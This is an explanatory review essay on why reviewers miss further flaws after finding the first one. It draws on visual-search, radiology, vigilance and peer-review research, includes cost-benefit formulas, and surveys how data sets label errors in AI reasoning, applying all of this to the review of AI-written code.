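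The mix of scenes in the forest task gave people a reason to search less after finding an easy face. Each lay participant saw 60 scenes. Of these, 36 had an easy face, and 12 of those also had a faint one. The other 24 had no easy face, and 12 of them had a faint one. A faint face was therefore present in a third of the scenes with an easy face and half of the scenes without one. The participants didn't know these figures, but they may have picked up a sense of them during the task. Whether it was sensible to stop sooner also depends on how serious a miss would be.

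Hollingworth and colleagues found early termination when others had not, and they list the relative rarity of two-face scenes as one possible reason. In an earlier study with the same kind of images, *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* (2023), Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues had varied this rarity by showing different groups different proportions of two-face scenes. They predicted that people who rarely saw two faces would stop earlier and so miss more second faces, and the loss was indeed larger when two-face scenes were rarer. Because the researchers controlled the proportions, this is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of patient and impatient people. But rarity could also make people less willing to report a doubtful face, so a larger loss doesn't by itself prove that they stopped sooner.

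In *“Satisfaction” in search*, Stothart and Brockmole (2019) sometimes asked people who had found a first target whether they thought there was a second. According to Adamo and colleagues, people who were more inclined to expect another target searched for longer after the first find, and those who were less inclined to expect one missed more. Expectation could be the cause, but it could also be a result, because people who search for longer find more second targets and may learn to expect more.

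Hartzell (2017), in *Expectations Influence Visual Search*, dealt with this problem by teaching people what to expect. Thirty-six students learned that a circle or a square shown before a search went with particular combinations of colored Ts. They then looked for one or two Ts among 32 colored letters while a camera tracked their eyes. When the shape and the first T together made a second T seem unlikely, the students stopped sooner and missed the second T more often. They also looked less at letters in colors they didn't expect. Similarly, a code reviewer who expects any further bugs to be in the invoice list might read for several more minutes without looking at the access check.

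An expectation helps people find a second target only if it concerns that target. In *Great expectations*, the experiment on instructions, 39 students read that each screen would have "0, 1, or 2" Ts and 45 read that it would have "1 or 2". Every screen actually had one or two. The students who thought a screen might be empty gave up sooner when they found nothing. When they missed a lone faint T, they had searched for an average of 9.4 seconds, while the other group had searched for 13.7 seconds, close to the 15-second limit. They found 70.3% of the lone faint Ts, compared with 82.6% for the other group.

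The difference disappeared after the first find. On screens with one T, the two groups took about equally long to finish once students had found it. On screens with two Ts, both groups found the faint one about 65% of the time. The promise of at least one target kept people searching until they found one, but gave them no reason to look for another. Because the promise raised the hit rate only for lone Ts, it also made the measured loss larger, at about 18 points with the promise and 5 without it.

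If the same is true of code, telling reviewers that a patch has a flaw would make them more likely to find one, but wouldn't help them find the security hole once they had noticed the missing invoice. For that, they would need a reason to think a patch with one flaw may well have more.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken expectation. The difference between the two groups of students was there at the start and lasted through all 297 screens, even though both groups saw the same mix of targets. The students received no feedback on their accuracy after the practice trials. Those who stopped searching early found fewer targets, so targets seemed as scarce as they had expected.

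*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* makes a similar point about searches outside the laboratory. A person who looks for scissors in a drawer and doesn't find them assumes they aren't there, and doesn't find out if that was wrong. A reviewer who usually stops after the first flaw will find few second flaws and may likewise come to believe they are rare, unless someone else reports the ones the reviewer missed.

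## When stopping at the first flaw is the rule or the right choice

A reviewer who notices the missing invoice and sends the patch back without reading further has made a mistake if the job was to find every flaw and more reading was still worthwhile. But if the reviewer was following instructions to stop, or judged correctly that more reading wasn't worth the time, stopping was a sensible decision. A recording of the review would look the same in each case, so to tell them apart we need to know what the task required and how useful a few more minutes of reading would have been.

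### What another minute is worth

After finding one flaw, a reviewer who wants to save time overall should keep looking as long as:

chance another flaw remains × chance the next minute finds it × cost of missing it > cost of a minute

The middle term is the chance of finding the flaw in the next minute if there is one. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the invoice patch has another flaw, and that a minute of reading would reveal it 5% of the time. If the company would later spend 600 minutes dealing with a missed flaw, the next minute of reading saves an average of:

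0.10 × 0.05 × 600 = 3 minutes

That is more than the minute it costs, so the reviewer should read on. Each minute that turns up nothing makes it less likely that there is anything to find. The search should end once the chance of another flaw falls to:

1 ÷ (0.05 × 600) = 3.3%

A reviewer would have a 95% chance of missing a flaw in any given minute, so each minute without a find multiplies the odds that a flaw remains by 0.95. If the chance of a flaw starts at 10%, it falls to 3.3% after 23 such minutes. A reviewer who follows the rule will still miss a flaw in about 3% of such patches, so a missed flaw doesn't prove that the reviewer stopped too soon.

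Reading on is also not worthwhile for a reviewer who is very unlikely to recognise the flaw. If a reviewer with no security training has only a 0.1% chance per minute of noticing the missing access check, another minute of reading saves 0.06 minutes on average. That reviewer should stop and ask a specialist.

The figure of 600 minutes matches an example from Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of whether AI saves time once people have dealt with the errors it lets through. In the example, an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. The tool is worth using only if a defect costs less than this to deal with later:

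18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes

Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost, and also calculates it for a published experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem that the model handled badly. One group finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but gave a wrong answer 24.5 percentage points more often. The time saved was worth it only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

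*Counting the Bandages* also has a formula for the error rate below which checking an AI draft no longer pays:

threshold = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an existing defect, *c* is the loss from missing it, and *R* is the effort of repairing it once found. A 5% chance of finding the defect each minute makes κ 20 minutes. If repairs take no effort, the threshold is 20 ÷ 600, the same 3.3% as before.

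Under this formula, workers who know how often the AI errs and check accordingly let through about the same share of defects whether the AI is mediocre or good. With a better model they check less, and the finished work contains fewer errors only once the model is so good that they don't need to check at all.

In the model, a draft has at most one defect that matters, so a worker who stops after finding it loses nothing. A reviewer can apply the threshold after finding one flaw only by treating the rest of the patch as a new draft with its own chance of a flaw.

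### Acting on a wrong estimate

The rule gives bad results when the reviewer's estimate is wrong. If the true chance of another flaw is 10% but the reviewer thinks it is 1%, the reviewer will stop at once. Missed flaws then waste an average of 60 minutes per patch. Under Lijo's formulas, 22 minutes of checking would have reduced that loss to 20 minutes, for a total of 42. The wrong estimate therefore wastes 18 minutes per patch, though the reviewer appears to work faster because they spent no time checking.

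Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer. One model checked financial briefs drafted by another, each with nine figures and at most one planted error. The reviewing model could look up the original figures, and it was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

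When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model's choices roughly followed this arithmetic. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in about three-quarters of its reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked everything. It rarely made only some of the lookups, although a few would have caught some of the errors.

In another condition, 30% of the drafts had an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no finished brief had a wrong figure. The wrong figures remained only because the model checked less, since it corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it.

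We can't infer from this experiment how people would behave. It also doesn't show what an AI reviewer does after finding one flaw, because no draft had a second planted error. But it illustrates how a reviewer with a false belief, such as that second flaws are rare, can reason correctly from it and still stop too soon.

### When one flaw is enough to reject

Suppose the company throws away any patch with a serious bug and has the AI agent write a new one. Any flaw the reviewer didn't report disappears along with the old patch. Overlooking it does almost no harm, so the reviewer should stop after finding the missing invoice. The only reason to continue would be to learn what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, in case it repeats them.

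But developers often keep a rejected patch. They or the agent fix the reported flaw and send the patch back with the security hole still in it. Stopping early is then harmless only if someone reads the whole patch again. A reviewer who assumes a colleague has checked the rest may look only at the lines that changed.

Suppose the next review has an even chance of catching the hole, and that catching it then costs 15 minutes for another round of repairs. The average cost of missing it now is:

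0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 15 ≈ 308 minutes

With the same 5% chance per minute, the reviewer should keep looking until the chance of another flaw falls to 6.5%. This search is shorter than the one before approving a patch, but if the chance of another flaw is 10% after finding the first, the reviewer should continue.

Reporting one flaw at a time also interrupts both the developer and the reviewer in every round. The repair may build on the flaw that nobody reported. For example, an agent told only about the missing invoice might fetch it with the same function that lacks the access check, which leaves more code to change when someone finds that flaw.

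Journal peer review of human-written papers offers a partial test of whether people stop once they have reason to reject, because reviewers both list errors and recommend a verdict. In a study published in 1998, Baxt and colleagues sent an invented manuscript with planted errors to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. Reviewers who recommended rejection identified about 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions about 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%.

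The reviewers who rejected the paper therefore listed more errors. However, someone who notices more errors has more reason to reject, so we can't tell from this comparison whether deciding to reject cut the search short. These reviewers still didn't list about three-fifths of the major errors, though they may have noticed some of them.

In a larger experiment published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports 607 participants.

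The averages show that many reviewers reported more than one error, though reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the errors. But the averages combine reviewers who reached different verdicts, so we can't tell from them whether reviewers who rejected a paper listed fewer errors than they would have otherwise. A study could test this by comparing reviews of two matched versions of a paper, only one of which has an obviously fatal error.

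### When flaws cluster

Finding one flaw can also be a reason to search longer, because an agent that misunderstood the request may have made several mistakes in the same patch.

Suppose the agent misunderstands one request in five. In those patches, the invoice list and the access check each have a 40% chance of being wrong. In the other patches, each has a 5% chance. Before reading, the reviewer should put the chance of a faulty access check at 12%. If the list turns out to be broken, there is a two-thirds chance that the agent misunderstood the request, and the chance that the access check is also faulty becomes:

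(2/3 × 40%) + (1/3 × 5%) = 28%

If the list works, the chance falls to about 10%. With the same detection rate and costs as before, a reviewer who finds the list broken should be willing to search for 48 more minutes, compared with only 23 if the list works. In this case, finding the first flaw is a reason to search longer rather than stop.

In the forest experiment, faint faces were less common in scenes with an easily spotted one, so it made some sense to search for less time after finding a face. Doing the same would be a mistake when reviewing work in which flaws cluster.

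*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that errors cluster. Experts labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks with tools such as web search. Depending on the set of tasks, between 32% and 65% of the steps in failed attempts were wrong, compared with between 4% and 14% in successful ones. Failed attempts at one set of research questions averaged 7.8 steps, of which about five were wrong.

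These figures exaggerate how often separate flaws occur together. Under the labelling rules, once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated, so one early misreading can be counted as five wrong steps. The figures also describe agents' actions, so they don't measure how strongly flaws cluster in finished code or prose.

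### Labelling only the first error

Developers train some models to judge the individual steps of an AI's reasoning, using examples in which people have marked steps as right or wrong. In many of these projects, the rule is to stop at the first wrong step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to read AI solutions to grade-school problems and mark the first major mistake. The researchers then labelled every step before the mistake as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. This gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, though each person marked at most one step per solution.

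*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a similar rule for PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on steps in AI solutions to harder mathematics problems. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, the task ended as soon as the labeller marked a step as wrong, so later steps got no label.

Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. They were comparing step-by-step labels with a single verdict on the whole solution, and marking later mistakes would have given the step labels an even greater advantage in information. Stopping at the first mistake also kept the amount of labelling work similar for the two methods. When a solution has no easily checked final answer, a person has to find a mistake to know the solution is wrong, so marking the first one takes little extra work.

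Another reason to stop at the first error is that it may be unclear what counts as a second one. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 AI solutions to puzzles such as sorting words. Their annotators skipped everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can be logically correct but depend on the earlier mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) likewise calls the correctness of individual steps after an error "ill-defined".

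An invented solution with two separate mistakes illustrates the problem. The table applies three labelling rules to it.

| Step in the AI's solution | Stop at the first error | Everything after an error is wrong | Wrong until corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 54 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 54 + 6 = 60 | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| In fact 7 × 8 = 56, so the total is 62 | No label | Wrong | Correct |
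| Half of 62 is 32 | No label | Wrong | Wrong |

The rules give counts of one, four and three wrong steps, but the AI made two separate mistakes. So none of these counts could be used as the number of flaws present when calculating a reviewer's hit rate.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object to rules that ignore or reject everything after the first error. Newer models often notice and correct their own mistakes, as in the third step of the table. Labels that end at the first error contain no examples of these corrections. In one word-sorting solution from BIG-Bench Mistake, for example, the AI drops the word "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, then puts it back in the right place in its fifth. An annotator told to stop at the first error would skip the fifth step.

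To see whether this matters, Yang and colleagues tested three models that score reasoning steps. All the solutions reached the right answer, but some contained a mistake that the AI had then corrected. The scoring models correctly accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the error-free solutions, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of the self-corrected ones.

Stop-at-first-error labels can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the largest drop learned from automatic labels based on how often an AI could reach the right answer from each step. Yang and colleagues propose the "wrong until corrected" rule instead. They used an AI to label 1.7 million examples by this rule, and a scoring model trained on those labels judged individual steps better than the models they compared it with.

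### What current data sets do

Practice is now mixed. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, recorded only the first false step in 237 AI solutions to hard physics questions, because picking the most damaging error would have required another, less reliable judgement. Even so, in a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on exactly which step was the first false one.

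Researchers still use ProcessBench, a 2024 test in which a model has to name the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or declare the solution correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses it. Definitions of the first error vary. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid.

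Other data sets cover the whole output. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, divided 1,236 long AI solutions into sections and had people judge each one. The test requires models to find every section that contains an error. Within a section, however, the annotators still recorded only the step where an error first occurs. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), these labels also omit errors that the AI later corrected. That paper's annotators labelled individual sentences and included corrected errors.

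In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labeled all 1,860 steps in 200 AI solutions to competition problems. They marked 780 steps as incorrect, including any that followed from an earlier mistake. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, is closer to a count of separate flaws, because an error in one step doesn't automatically make later steps wrong and several steps can each have their own error.

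PRM800K can't be used to study whether labellers overlook later errors after finding one, because its stopping rule gave nearly all of them no chance to look. Labels for every step could be used to study this if the scoring rewarded finding all the errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) scores AI checkers this way, by the share of proofs in which they find every known error. Under that scoring, human reviewers who always stopped after one flaw would fail every proof with two or more.

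## Looking on but failing to see the next flaw

Some people keep searching after they find the first target but still miss the next one. Radiologists, for example, may look straight at an abnormality for several seconds and not report it.

Finding one target could make people who keep looking miss another, either by priming them to notice similar targets (perceptual set) or by taking up attention or memory they need for the next one (resource depletion). Researchers have tested both explanations with medical images, simulated luggage and screens of letters, but these tests are only indirect evidence about reviewing code or AI-written text.

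### Three kinds of miss

*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes how Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules and sorted the misses into three kinds. In a search error, the clinician never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, the clinician looks at it briefly and moves on, apparently without noticing anything. In a decision error, the clinician looks at it for a long time or keeps returning to it, which suggests that they considered and dismissed it.

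The first row of the table gives their results for missed nodules in general. The other rows come from studies of satisfaction of search.

| Images | Never looked at | Looked at but not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Kundel) | 30% | 70% (25% briefly, 45% for longer) |
| Chest X-rays (Berbaum) | about 7% | 93% (35% briefly, 58% for longer) |
| Chest images (Samuel) | 8% | about 90% |
| Letter screens (Cain) | 55% | 45% |

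Published accounts of the letter experiment differ on the share of misses that were search errors. The table uses 55.2%, from Adamo, one of the experimenters. Wu and Wolfe give 37.8%, with 24.3% as "resource depletion errors" and 20% as recognition and decision errors combined. The two accounts probably divide the same misses differently, since 55.2, 24.3 and 20 add up to 99.5. By Adamo's figure, people had looked at a little under half of the letters they missed. In the three chest studies, readers had looked at 70% to 93% of the abnormalities they missed, depending on the study.

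In their review, Adamo and colleagues suggest two reasons for this gap, though they note a lack of direct evidence. First, radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear and look there, while a T can be anywhere on the screen. Second, people usually recognise a T once they look at it, but an abnormality can resemble normal anatomy even to someone looking straight at it. In the letter search described in *Errors in visual search*, people almost never failed to report a T after looking at it for a long time.

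But radiologists don't always look in the right place. Wu and Wolfe report that search errors were the main kind in some abdominal X-ray examinations. Radiologists also missed more second abnormalities in images made with an injected dye, perhaps because the bright areas drew their attention away from the rest of the image.

The line between recognition and decision errors is uncertain because researchers usually draw it at a fixed viewing time, and some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In one experiment, Berbaum and colleagues asked radiologists to describe their search aloud as they read chest X-rays. Fewer of the misses were decision errors when judged by what the radiologists said than viewing times had suggested. The radiologists also missed fewer second abnormalities when they spoke, possibly because speaking made them search more deliberately.

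These percentages don't show what effect the first find had, because clinicians may look at most of the nodules they miss whether or not they have found something else. Samuel's study found 20% more recognition errors in images with several abnormalities than in images with one.

Experts can look at something without noticing it. In a study that Wu and Wolfe describe, 24 radiologists searched CT scans of the lungs for nodules, and the last scan had a picture of a gorilla in it. Twenty of them didn't notice the gorilla, although they had looked at it for an average of a third of a second. It didn't look like a nodule, which is small, white and round. Radiologists also have no reason to expect a gorilla in a lung, so they may be much better at noticing a real abnormality that they aren't searching for.

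### Looking for more of the same

If finding the first target creates a perceptual set, people should miss fewer second targets when they resemble the first. Early evidence came from X-rays of patients with several injuries. Finding one fracture reduced radiologists' detection of another less when both were minor than when one was major and the other minor. They may have been looking for more fractures like the one they had found. But the researchers compared the fractures by severity, not appearance, so the result is only suggestive.

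Letter experiments gave mixed results. Fleck and colleagues found that spotting one T made people more likely to miss the other even when both were faint, and in Cain's eye-tracking experiment it made no difference whether the two Ts had the same rotation. Adamo suggests that such experiments use too few kinds of target. Someone who sees the same two kinds of T hundreds of times may stay alert to both, whichever one they find first.

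He and his colleagues avoided this problem with a mobile game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage for nearly 100 kinds of prohibited items. Players who had found one item were more likely to find a second if it was the same color or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and its bullets. They did best when the two items were identical.

Players still missed some second items that were identical to the first, so Adamo and colleagues conclude in their review that perceptual set can't be the only cause. Their argument is weaker than it seems, because the study counted only the items players found after the first one, which can make detection appear to get worse even when it doesn't.

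Suppose players find a certain pistol in 80% of bags when it is the only prohibited item. If finding one pistol has no effect on finding another, they should find both in 64% of bags with two pistols and at least one in 96%. Among the bags in which they find one, the share in which they also find the other is:

64 ÷ 96 = 67%

Compared with 80%, this looks like a loss of 13 points. Some or all of the loss for identical items could therefore be an artefact. The same kind of bias affects pairs of different items, so it is less likely to explain why players did better with similar ones.

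The experiment with computer-generated breast images suggests that a perceptual set can slow people down without making them miss more. Undergraduates found far fewer second abnormalities when the second differed from the first, but experienced participants found similar and different ones equally often. Experienced participants still took longer to find a different one, at 5.7 seconds after the first abnormality compared with 3.9 seconds for a similar one. Undergraduates took 10.8 and 5.8 seconds, respectively. Adamo and colleagues suggest that experienced readers know masses and calcifications can occur together and switch more quickly from looking for one to looking for the other.

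A perceptual set may also matter less when targets are easy to recognise. In *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, people who had found a typical target were no more likely to miss an unusual one. The targets and distractors belonged to different categories, which made the search fairly easy. But finding a typical target didn't make people more likely to miss a second typical one either, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of similarity.

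### The cost of remembering a find

Resource depletion can affect the search for a second target whether or not it resembles the first. Someone who has found a target may keep its appearance and location in working memory, the small store that holds information while we use it. That could leave less capacity for judging whether the next item is a target.

Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, tested this by varying what happened to a target after someone found it. People found more second targets when the first one disappeared or turned a distinctive color, but not when an ordinary distractor replaced it.

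A found target might interfere by attracting the eye or taking up memory. Replacing it with a distractor removes the eye-catching item, but Cain and Mitroff argue that people still remember the target. Since only the other two changes helped, they conclude that memory load matters more.

A simpler explanation for the result is that people may forget which items they have checked and look at some of them again. They can't revisit an item that has disappeared, and they can easily skip one with a distinctive color, but they may have to check a new distractor. In Cain's eye-tracking experiment, people who looked back at the first target more often also missed more second targets. Under this explanation, memory still contributes to the misses, but by wasting search time rather than by making the next target harder to recognise.

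If a shortage of working memory causes the misses, giving people something else to remember should cause more of them. *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* (Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues, 2019) tested this prediction in three experiments. In the first, 30 students searched for one or two shapes, sometimes while remembering the colors of four squares. After finding an easy target, they found a second, faint one 49.6% of the time without the memory task and 49.2% with it. When the faint target was alone, they found it 65.3% and 61.4% of the time, respectively. The memory task therefore didn't increase the drop that followed finding an easy target.

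The other two experiments, in which students had to remember shapes, also showed no effect on second targets. But students remembered the shapes less well when they searched for two targets than when they searched for one. Perhaps the two tasks did compete for memory, and students gave priority to the search. These results are evidence against the simplest version of resource depletion, in which any extra load on memory causes more misses. The first target might still interfere if it uses the same kind of memory as the search.

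### A lapse after the find

Finding a flaw might also briefly reduce a reviewer's attention. When people watch a rapid stream of letters or pictures, they often miss a target that appears about 200 to 500 milliseconds after one they have noticed. Psychologists call this the attentional blink.

Adamo, Cain and Mitroff looked for a similar lapse in people searching at their own pace. They tracked the eye movements of 28 people searching screens that usually had both a dark T and a faint one. People were less likely to report the faint T if they looked at it between 135 and 405 milliseconds after looking away from the dark one than if they looked at it about a second after. They did better if they looked at it within the first 135 milliseconds, as people often do in experiments with rapid streams. Because the experimenters counted only faint Ts that people had looked at, stopping early can't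 explain the result.

The lapse can explain only some of the misses, since people usually look at the second target outside this short period. But in a separate study, people who recovered more slowly from the attentional blink also missed more second targets. Slow recovery could cause the misses directly, or it could be a sign of some broader difficulty with attention.

Nearby distractors may add to the demand on attention. Adamo and his colleagues analyzed searches by 90 people and counted the letters close to each T. After finding the dark T, people found 72.4% of faint Ts with no letters close by and 67.5% of those with two. When the faint T was the only target, they found about 94% in both cases.

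That difference fits resource depletion, but the single faint Ts may have been too easy. People found nearly all of them, so any effect of neighbours would have been hard to detect. An experiment with harder letters could show whether clutter makes targets harder to find only after the first one is found.

### The attentional template theory

In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues proposed a theory that combines perceptual set and resource depletion. It starts from the attentional template, a mental picture of what someone is looking for. People who have practised a search may keep this template in long-term memory, where it takes up little working memory. According to the theory, finding a target brings the template back into working memory, where it draws attention towards similar items and leaves less capacity for recognising anything else. Both effects weaken as the first target fades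 from working memory.

The theory mainly adds an account of how these effects change over time. People should be especially likely to miss a different target soon after the first find, and the difference between similar and different targets should shrink as they keep searching. Another possible reason why people who search for longer miss fewer second targets is that they are still looking when the effects of the first target wear off. But they also have more time to find things, which explains the same pattern without a template. In the forest experiment, stopping early could alone account for nearly all of the loss.

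Adamo and colleagues called their theory "largely untested", and later evidence is mixed. In the breast-image experiment, both undergraduates and experienced readers took longer to find a different kind of abnormality, as the theory predicts, but only the undergraduates missed more of them. The researchers suggest that the experienced readers may have switched templates. That is plausible, but the theory needs to specify when people switch, because almost any result would fit it if they can switch whenever they like.

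In *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, Adamo and Schmidt (2024) had people search for Ts and Ls of different shapes and rotations. People missed the second target more often when it differed from the first, but this effect appeared in searches of about a second or less. In one of the four studies, the researchers also measured the P300, a brain response that accompanies recognising a target. It was weaker when people found two different targets than when they found two similar ones. When they found only one, the P300 was the same whether or not the screen had a second, so people don't seem to have recognised the second target and then decided not to report it. Some may never have looked at it.

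The effect of similarity may last longer in more difficult images. Undergraduates missed a second abnormality in the breast images more often when it differed from the first, even though they typically took several seconds to find a second one. But no study has shown that a visual template lasts for minutes.

### What could carry over to reading

The experiments used only images, so we can only infer which of these mechanisms would still matter when people review code or a legal brief. That kind of review takes minutes or hours, and reviewers have to understand what they read.

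The half-second lapse is the least likely to matter. People move their eyes about four times a second, so it lasts about two glances. A reviewer who notices the missing invoice will probably stop to write a comment, and the lapse will be over by the time they return to the code.

A burden on working memory could last longer. To notice the missing access check, the reviewer has to remember that the invoice number came from the web address and that nothing has since compared it with the customer's account. That may be harder while they are still working out why the invoice list is wrong. Writing a comment about the first bug might help if it lets them stop thinking about that bug, much as removing a found target helped people searching for letters.

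A reviewer's first idea of what kind of bug they are dealing with could last for the whole review. Suppose the latest invoice is missing because the agent compared two dates incorrectly. The reviewer might then check every other date in the patch and pay little attention to who can open each invoice. This resembles a perceptual set, but the reviewer is following a theory about the agent's mistakes rather than a picture of a target, so the letter experiments provide little evidence for it. A closer parallel is Hartzell's experiment, in which students learned which colors to expect and looked less at the others.

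Such a theory can also be useful. An agent that has mishandled one date may well have mishandled others, and a reviewer who looks for them may find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The theory does harm when it leads the reviewer to look only for similar flaws.

Eye-tracking data would be harder to interpret for code than for X-rays. A missing access check has no location of its own, so the closest measure is whether the reviewer read the function where the check belongs. A reviewer who spends a minute there may just be trying to understand the function, so a long look doesn't mean they suspected a flaw and dismissed it. Asking reviewers afterwards which parts they read may not help much either. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people looked at a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought their eyes had been. They did no better than when they guessed where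 someone else would have looked.

An experiment could test whether the first bug affects what reviewers look for next by using three versions of a patch, all with the same missing access check. One version would also have an obvious access control flaw elsewhere, another would have an obvious date error, and the third would have no other flaw. Comparing the first two would show whether similarity between the flaws matters. The third would provide a baseline for telling whether the date error made reviewers miss the access check or the other access flaw helped them find it.

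## Tired reviewers and rare flaws

A reviewer can miss a flaw without having found another one first. They may have been reading for too long, since people detect less as a monitoring task goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Or they may have seen so few flaws lately that they no longer expect any. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. If the reviewer happens to have found a flaw earlier, either effect can look like satisfaction of search. The evidence comes from people watching displays, listening for tones and searching images, not from reviews of code or AI-written text.

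### Two hours at the clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, accuracy in Mackworth's results, published in 1948, fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

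Mackworth could reduce or prevent the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay closer attention had no effect.

The double jump in the clock test is over in a moment, whereas a faulty line of code stays on the screen. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reports that the psychologist Donald Broadbent found no decline in detection for signals that stay in view. Code reviewers can also set their own pace and reread what they didn't take in. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which the ability to detect cancer did not decline with time. The clock test is therefore weak evidence that someone will miss more flaws after half an hour of code review, though a bored reviewer may still start to skim.

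### Which tasks show the decline

In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else, fell over time in most conditions. The median fall was about half the size of the random variation in people's scores.

The loss was largest when people had to compare rapid sights or sounds with a remembered standard, for example to notice that one tone in a series was slightly louder than usual. At a slow pace, these tasks showed almost no loss. But when people had to compare symbols, such as letters or digits, with a remembered standard, a faster pace made the predicted loss slightly smaller. This symbol task is probably the closest match to checking code against a requirement, though only a loose one.

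Researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity falls or people just become more reluctant to report a target. *The vigilance decrement* explains that this reluctance can look like a loss of sensitivity when people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, because their hit rate can fall but their false-alarm rate can't fall much further. A 2021 experiment that used a method less prone to this problem found a loss of sensitivity, greater reluctance and more lapses, in which people failed to respond. Later studies with the same method found only the reluctance and the lapses.

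### Too much work or too little

One explanation for the decline is overload, meaning that watching for a rare signal uses up people's mental resources faster than they can restore them. Hemmerich and colleagues report that some experiments found steeper declines on more demanding tasks, and that sleep deprivation made the decline worse.

The rival explanation is underload, which holds that the task is so dull that people's minds wander. In support of this view, people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and in some experiments they did better when the task was more varied or when they had a second task.

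More complex tasks should make the decline worse under the overload account and milder under the underload account, but experimental results are mixed. When people watched three displays at once, their detection began to fall from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Perhaps a moderate load works best. One recent study found no decline at a middle level of difficulty, but later studies have not always replicated this.

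Rest breaks help, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because a break could restore an exhausted person or relieve a bored one. The difference matters more for a code reviewer, because an overloaded reviewer needs a smaller patch, while a bored one might do better with a harder job.

### Guns in one bag out of a hundred

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked untrained people to search simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images had one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, as Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. This suggests that they had become less willing to say "yes", not just worse at seeing the targets.

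Becoming less willing can be a sensible response to rarity. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is:

*c* = ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) ÷ *d*′

Here *p* is the share of items with a target, *d*′ is the searcher's sensitivity, and *c* is how far the threshold for saying "yes" is above the neutral point. Suppose *d*′ is 3. When half the items have a target, *c* is 0, and the searcher misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of the other items. When 1% have a target, *c* rises to 1.5, and the searcher misses 51% of targets but raises a false alarm on only about one item in 800. Misses and false alarms together then make up 0.6% of all items, compared with 7% if the searcher had kept the neutral threshold.

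The people in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of the targets, so they may have shifted their threshold less than this formula recommends. But the formula treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. A security hole that reaches customers usually does far more harm than a needless comment on a patch, so a code reviewer should keep a lower threshold for flagging flaws.

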